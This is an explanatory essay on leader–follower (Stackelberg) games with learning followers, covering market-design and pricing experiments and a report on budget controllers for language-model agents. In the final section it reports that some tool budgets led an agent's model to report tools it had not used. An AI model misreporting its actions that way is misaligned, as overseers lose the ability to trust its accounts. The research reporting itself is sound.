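A small example shows why the leader must also learn from the unrewarded part. Suppose the leader plays 1 with probability p and otherwise plays 0. The follower sees one unrewarded draw and copies it, and then the leader draws again for the final game. The leader gains 2 if the follower plays 1 and loses 1 if it plays 1 itself, so it averages 2p − p = p and should always play 1. But the follower's move is already fixed by the final game, where playing 1 only reduces the leader's payoff by 1. A program that learns only from that game will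 therefore lower p when it should raise it.

### A market with messages

The first test is a market for a single item, with the market's designer as the leader. The designer chooses the order in which to visit the buyers and offers each one the item at a fixed price. A buyer accepts if the item is worth more to them than the price, and the first acceptance ends the sale. The designer wants the item to go to the buyer who values it most, so its payoff is the winner's value, which economists call welfare. The price does not count toward this payoff because it is only a transfer.

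In one of the examples, an item is worth 0.2 to the first buyer with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise. It is worth 0 or 0.4 to the second buyer with equal probability. A designer who could see these values would give the item to the buyer who values it more, and its average value to the recipient would be 0.44. A designer who can only post prices should offer it to the second buyer for 0.2 and, if they refuse, to the first buyer for free, which gives an average of 0.38. One time in ten, this gives the item to the second buyer, who values it at 0.4, when the first buyer values it at 1.

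Now suppose each buyer sends a message, "low" or "high", before the offers begin. The best rule responds like this, and after any refusal it offers the item to the other buyer for free.

| First buyer's message | Second buyer's message | First offer |
|---|---|---|
| low or high | low | first buyer, price 0 |
| low | high | second buyer, price 0.2 |
| high | high | first buyer, price 0.4 |

If the buyers are honest, the item always goes to whoever values it most, and welfare averages 0.44. A first buyer with a value of 1 expects a gain of 0.8 from saying "high" and 0.5 from saying "low". A second buyer with a value of 0.4 expects 0.16 from "high" and nothing from "low". Buyers with low values are indifferent between saying "high" and "low" when the others are honest, so the market has several equilibria, but in all of them the item goes to the buyer with the higher value.

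The learning program had to find a rule without being given this one. Its simulated buyers used multiplicative weights to learn which message to send. They began with both messages equally likely and, after each trial, shifted weight towards the message that would have earned more. They continued until no buyer could gain more than 0.05 by switching to one fixed message. That tolerance is fairly loose, since the first buyer expects to earn only 0.1 when the item is worth 0.2 to them.

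Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried markets in which each buyer's value could be any of three to six evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, still with two messages. They trained the program 25 times on each market. The table gives the average of the best result from each run.

| Possible values per buyer | Highest possible welfare | Best posted prices, no messages | Learned rule with messages | Runs that reached the highest welfare |
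|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.690 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.694 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0% |

The learned rules beat the best posted prices in every market, but the advantage would be smaller if the table used each run's final rule. With five possible values, no run's final rule reached the highest welfare.

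The comparison is also narrow. Posted prices without messages give the designer no information before its first offer, so messages help, as expected. A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid would reach the highest possible welfare in every row, because honest bidding is always a best reply. The experiment therefore tests the training method on problems with known answers, and the method does well. But nobody would need these rules to sell one item to two buyers.

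### If real followers learn differently

The theorem concerns followers who learn in the specified way, and when there are several equilibria, the outcome depends heavily on that specification. Suppose the heating company trains against simulated factories that learn by trial and error. If each factory begins by connecting half the time, connecting earns 2.5 on average and a boiler earns 2, so both factories connect more and more often, and the company concludes that its menu is worth 10. If each begins by connecting a quarter of the time, connecting earns only 1.75 on average, so both factories end up with boilers and the same menu is worth nothing.

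So the learned value rests on one particular guess about how the followers settle on an equilibrium, and is neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic value. The guess may be implicit in a detail such as the starting weights. A company that wanted some protection against a wrong guess could train against factories with many different starting points, or check its chosen menu against the worst of them.

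A second experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues shows how much the path of learning matters. An online platform decides which of two sellers to show to its customers, who choose by the logit formula. The sellers set prices with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that can settle on high prices without any agreement. The sellers' costs are either 1 or 1.5, and the platform sees only their prices. To maximise customers' average gain, it commits to a rule for which sellers to display at each pair of prices.

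| Display rule | Customers' average gain |
|---|---|
| Show any seller who charges 1.55 or less | 0.643 |
| Hand-made rule that rewards undercutting | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, average of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median run | 0.743 |

The hand-made rule shows both sellers if both charge no more than about 1.31. If either charges more, it shows only the cheaper one, or both if they charge the same, but it never shows a seller who charges more than 1.55. The learned rules beat the simple price cap by 8.4 per cent but on average did worse than the hand-made rule, because five of the 25 runs went badly. The best learned rule scored 0.755.

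That learned rule and the hand-made one differ only when the sellers charge different prices, which they never do at the end of learning. Yet when costs were low, sellers under the learned rule settled at 1.31 in all 25 tests, while those under the hand-made rule did so in 20 and charged more in the other five. In a single round under the hand-made rule, the only equilibrium in which sellers do not randomise is for both to charge 1.31, so an analysis of that round would have predicted 1.31 in every test. The platform gained by changing what sellers experienced while they were still experimenting. That gain depends on how they experiment, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether it would hold against sellers that learn differently.

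They also warn that a leader optimised against a simulation may exploit its errors and then fail with real followers. The risk grows when the simulated follower is itself an approximation. To save time in a trading game based on *Space Invaders*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a single follower in advance on many possible leaders, and gave it only the five prices the current leader had committed to. The results favoured whoever led, with ammunition selling for 0.66 on average when the seller led and 0.24 when the buyer led. But a follower trained in this way may respond badly to a leader unlike those in its training.

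### Language-model agents as followers

Some companies now face a version of this problem in their own software. An agent built on a language model answers a request in several turns, and each turn requires a choice of how much of the earlier conversation to keep, how detailed to make the prompt and how much the agent may use tools such as search. The provider charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, treats this problem as a game with one leader and one follower.

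The leader is a controller that sets two numbers at each turn, a quality target and a subsidy between 0 and 1. The follower is the part of the system that carries out the task, and it picks the levels of history, prompt detail and tool use. Its payoff is the quality of the answer, minus the unsubsidised part of the token cost, minus a penalty if quality falls short of the target. The leader's objective is to save tokens without letting quality drop, but it can only make some levels more attractive to the follower.

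For example, suppose a thorough answer has a quality of 0.9 and uses 1,000 tokens, a brief one has a quality of 0.8 and uses 500, and each 1,000 tokens costs the follower 0.3. Without a subsidy or a quality target, the thorough answer is worth 0.6 to the follower and the brief one 0.65, so it gives the brief one. If a subsidy covers half the token cost, the values become 0.75 and 0.725, and it gives the thorough one. A quality target of 0.9 would have the same effect if the follower's payoff fell by the amount its answer missed the target.

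Wang first trained a model of the follower to imitate examples, then froze it and trained the controller against it by reinforcement learning. The controller often chose badly. In 80 per cent of the cases checked, one version chose a level that Wang's tests had linked to problems, such as very long prompts or tool budgets that led the model to report tools it had not used. Wang therefore restricted each of the three levels to a range with a fixed floor and ceiling. After this change, no choice exceeded the thresholds for these problems, but this was guaranteed because every ceiling lies at or below them.

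The main test compared five strategies on 20 conversations of three turns each. One of the two repaired controllers used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4 per cent fewer than the 704 used by a cautious fixed policy. The other used 817. Another language model graded the answers and scored the first controller almost the same as the fixed policy, 0.894 against 0.899. The test covered only 60 turns per strategy, and Wang notes that failing to detect a difference in quality does not prove that there is none.

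The link to game theory is also looser than the name suggests. The follower learned to imitate examples that recorded rule-of-thumb preferences, and Wang did not show that the trained follower chooses what is best for it under a given subsidy. The fixed ranges override some of its choices, as the floors and ceilings that a leader sets for a biased follower would. Much of the saving may come from these ranges, but the test did not separate their effect from that of the subsidies and targets.

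The quality predicted by Wang's simulator had almost no correlation with the quality of real answers. When Wang replayed old conversations, the repaired controller gave too small a tool budget to 64 per cent of the programming tasks that needed tools. A further correction cut this to 1 per cent but reduced the estimated saving from 47 to 35 per cent. In real use, the system has so far logged its recommendations without acting on them.
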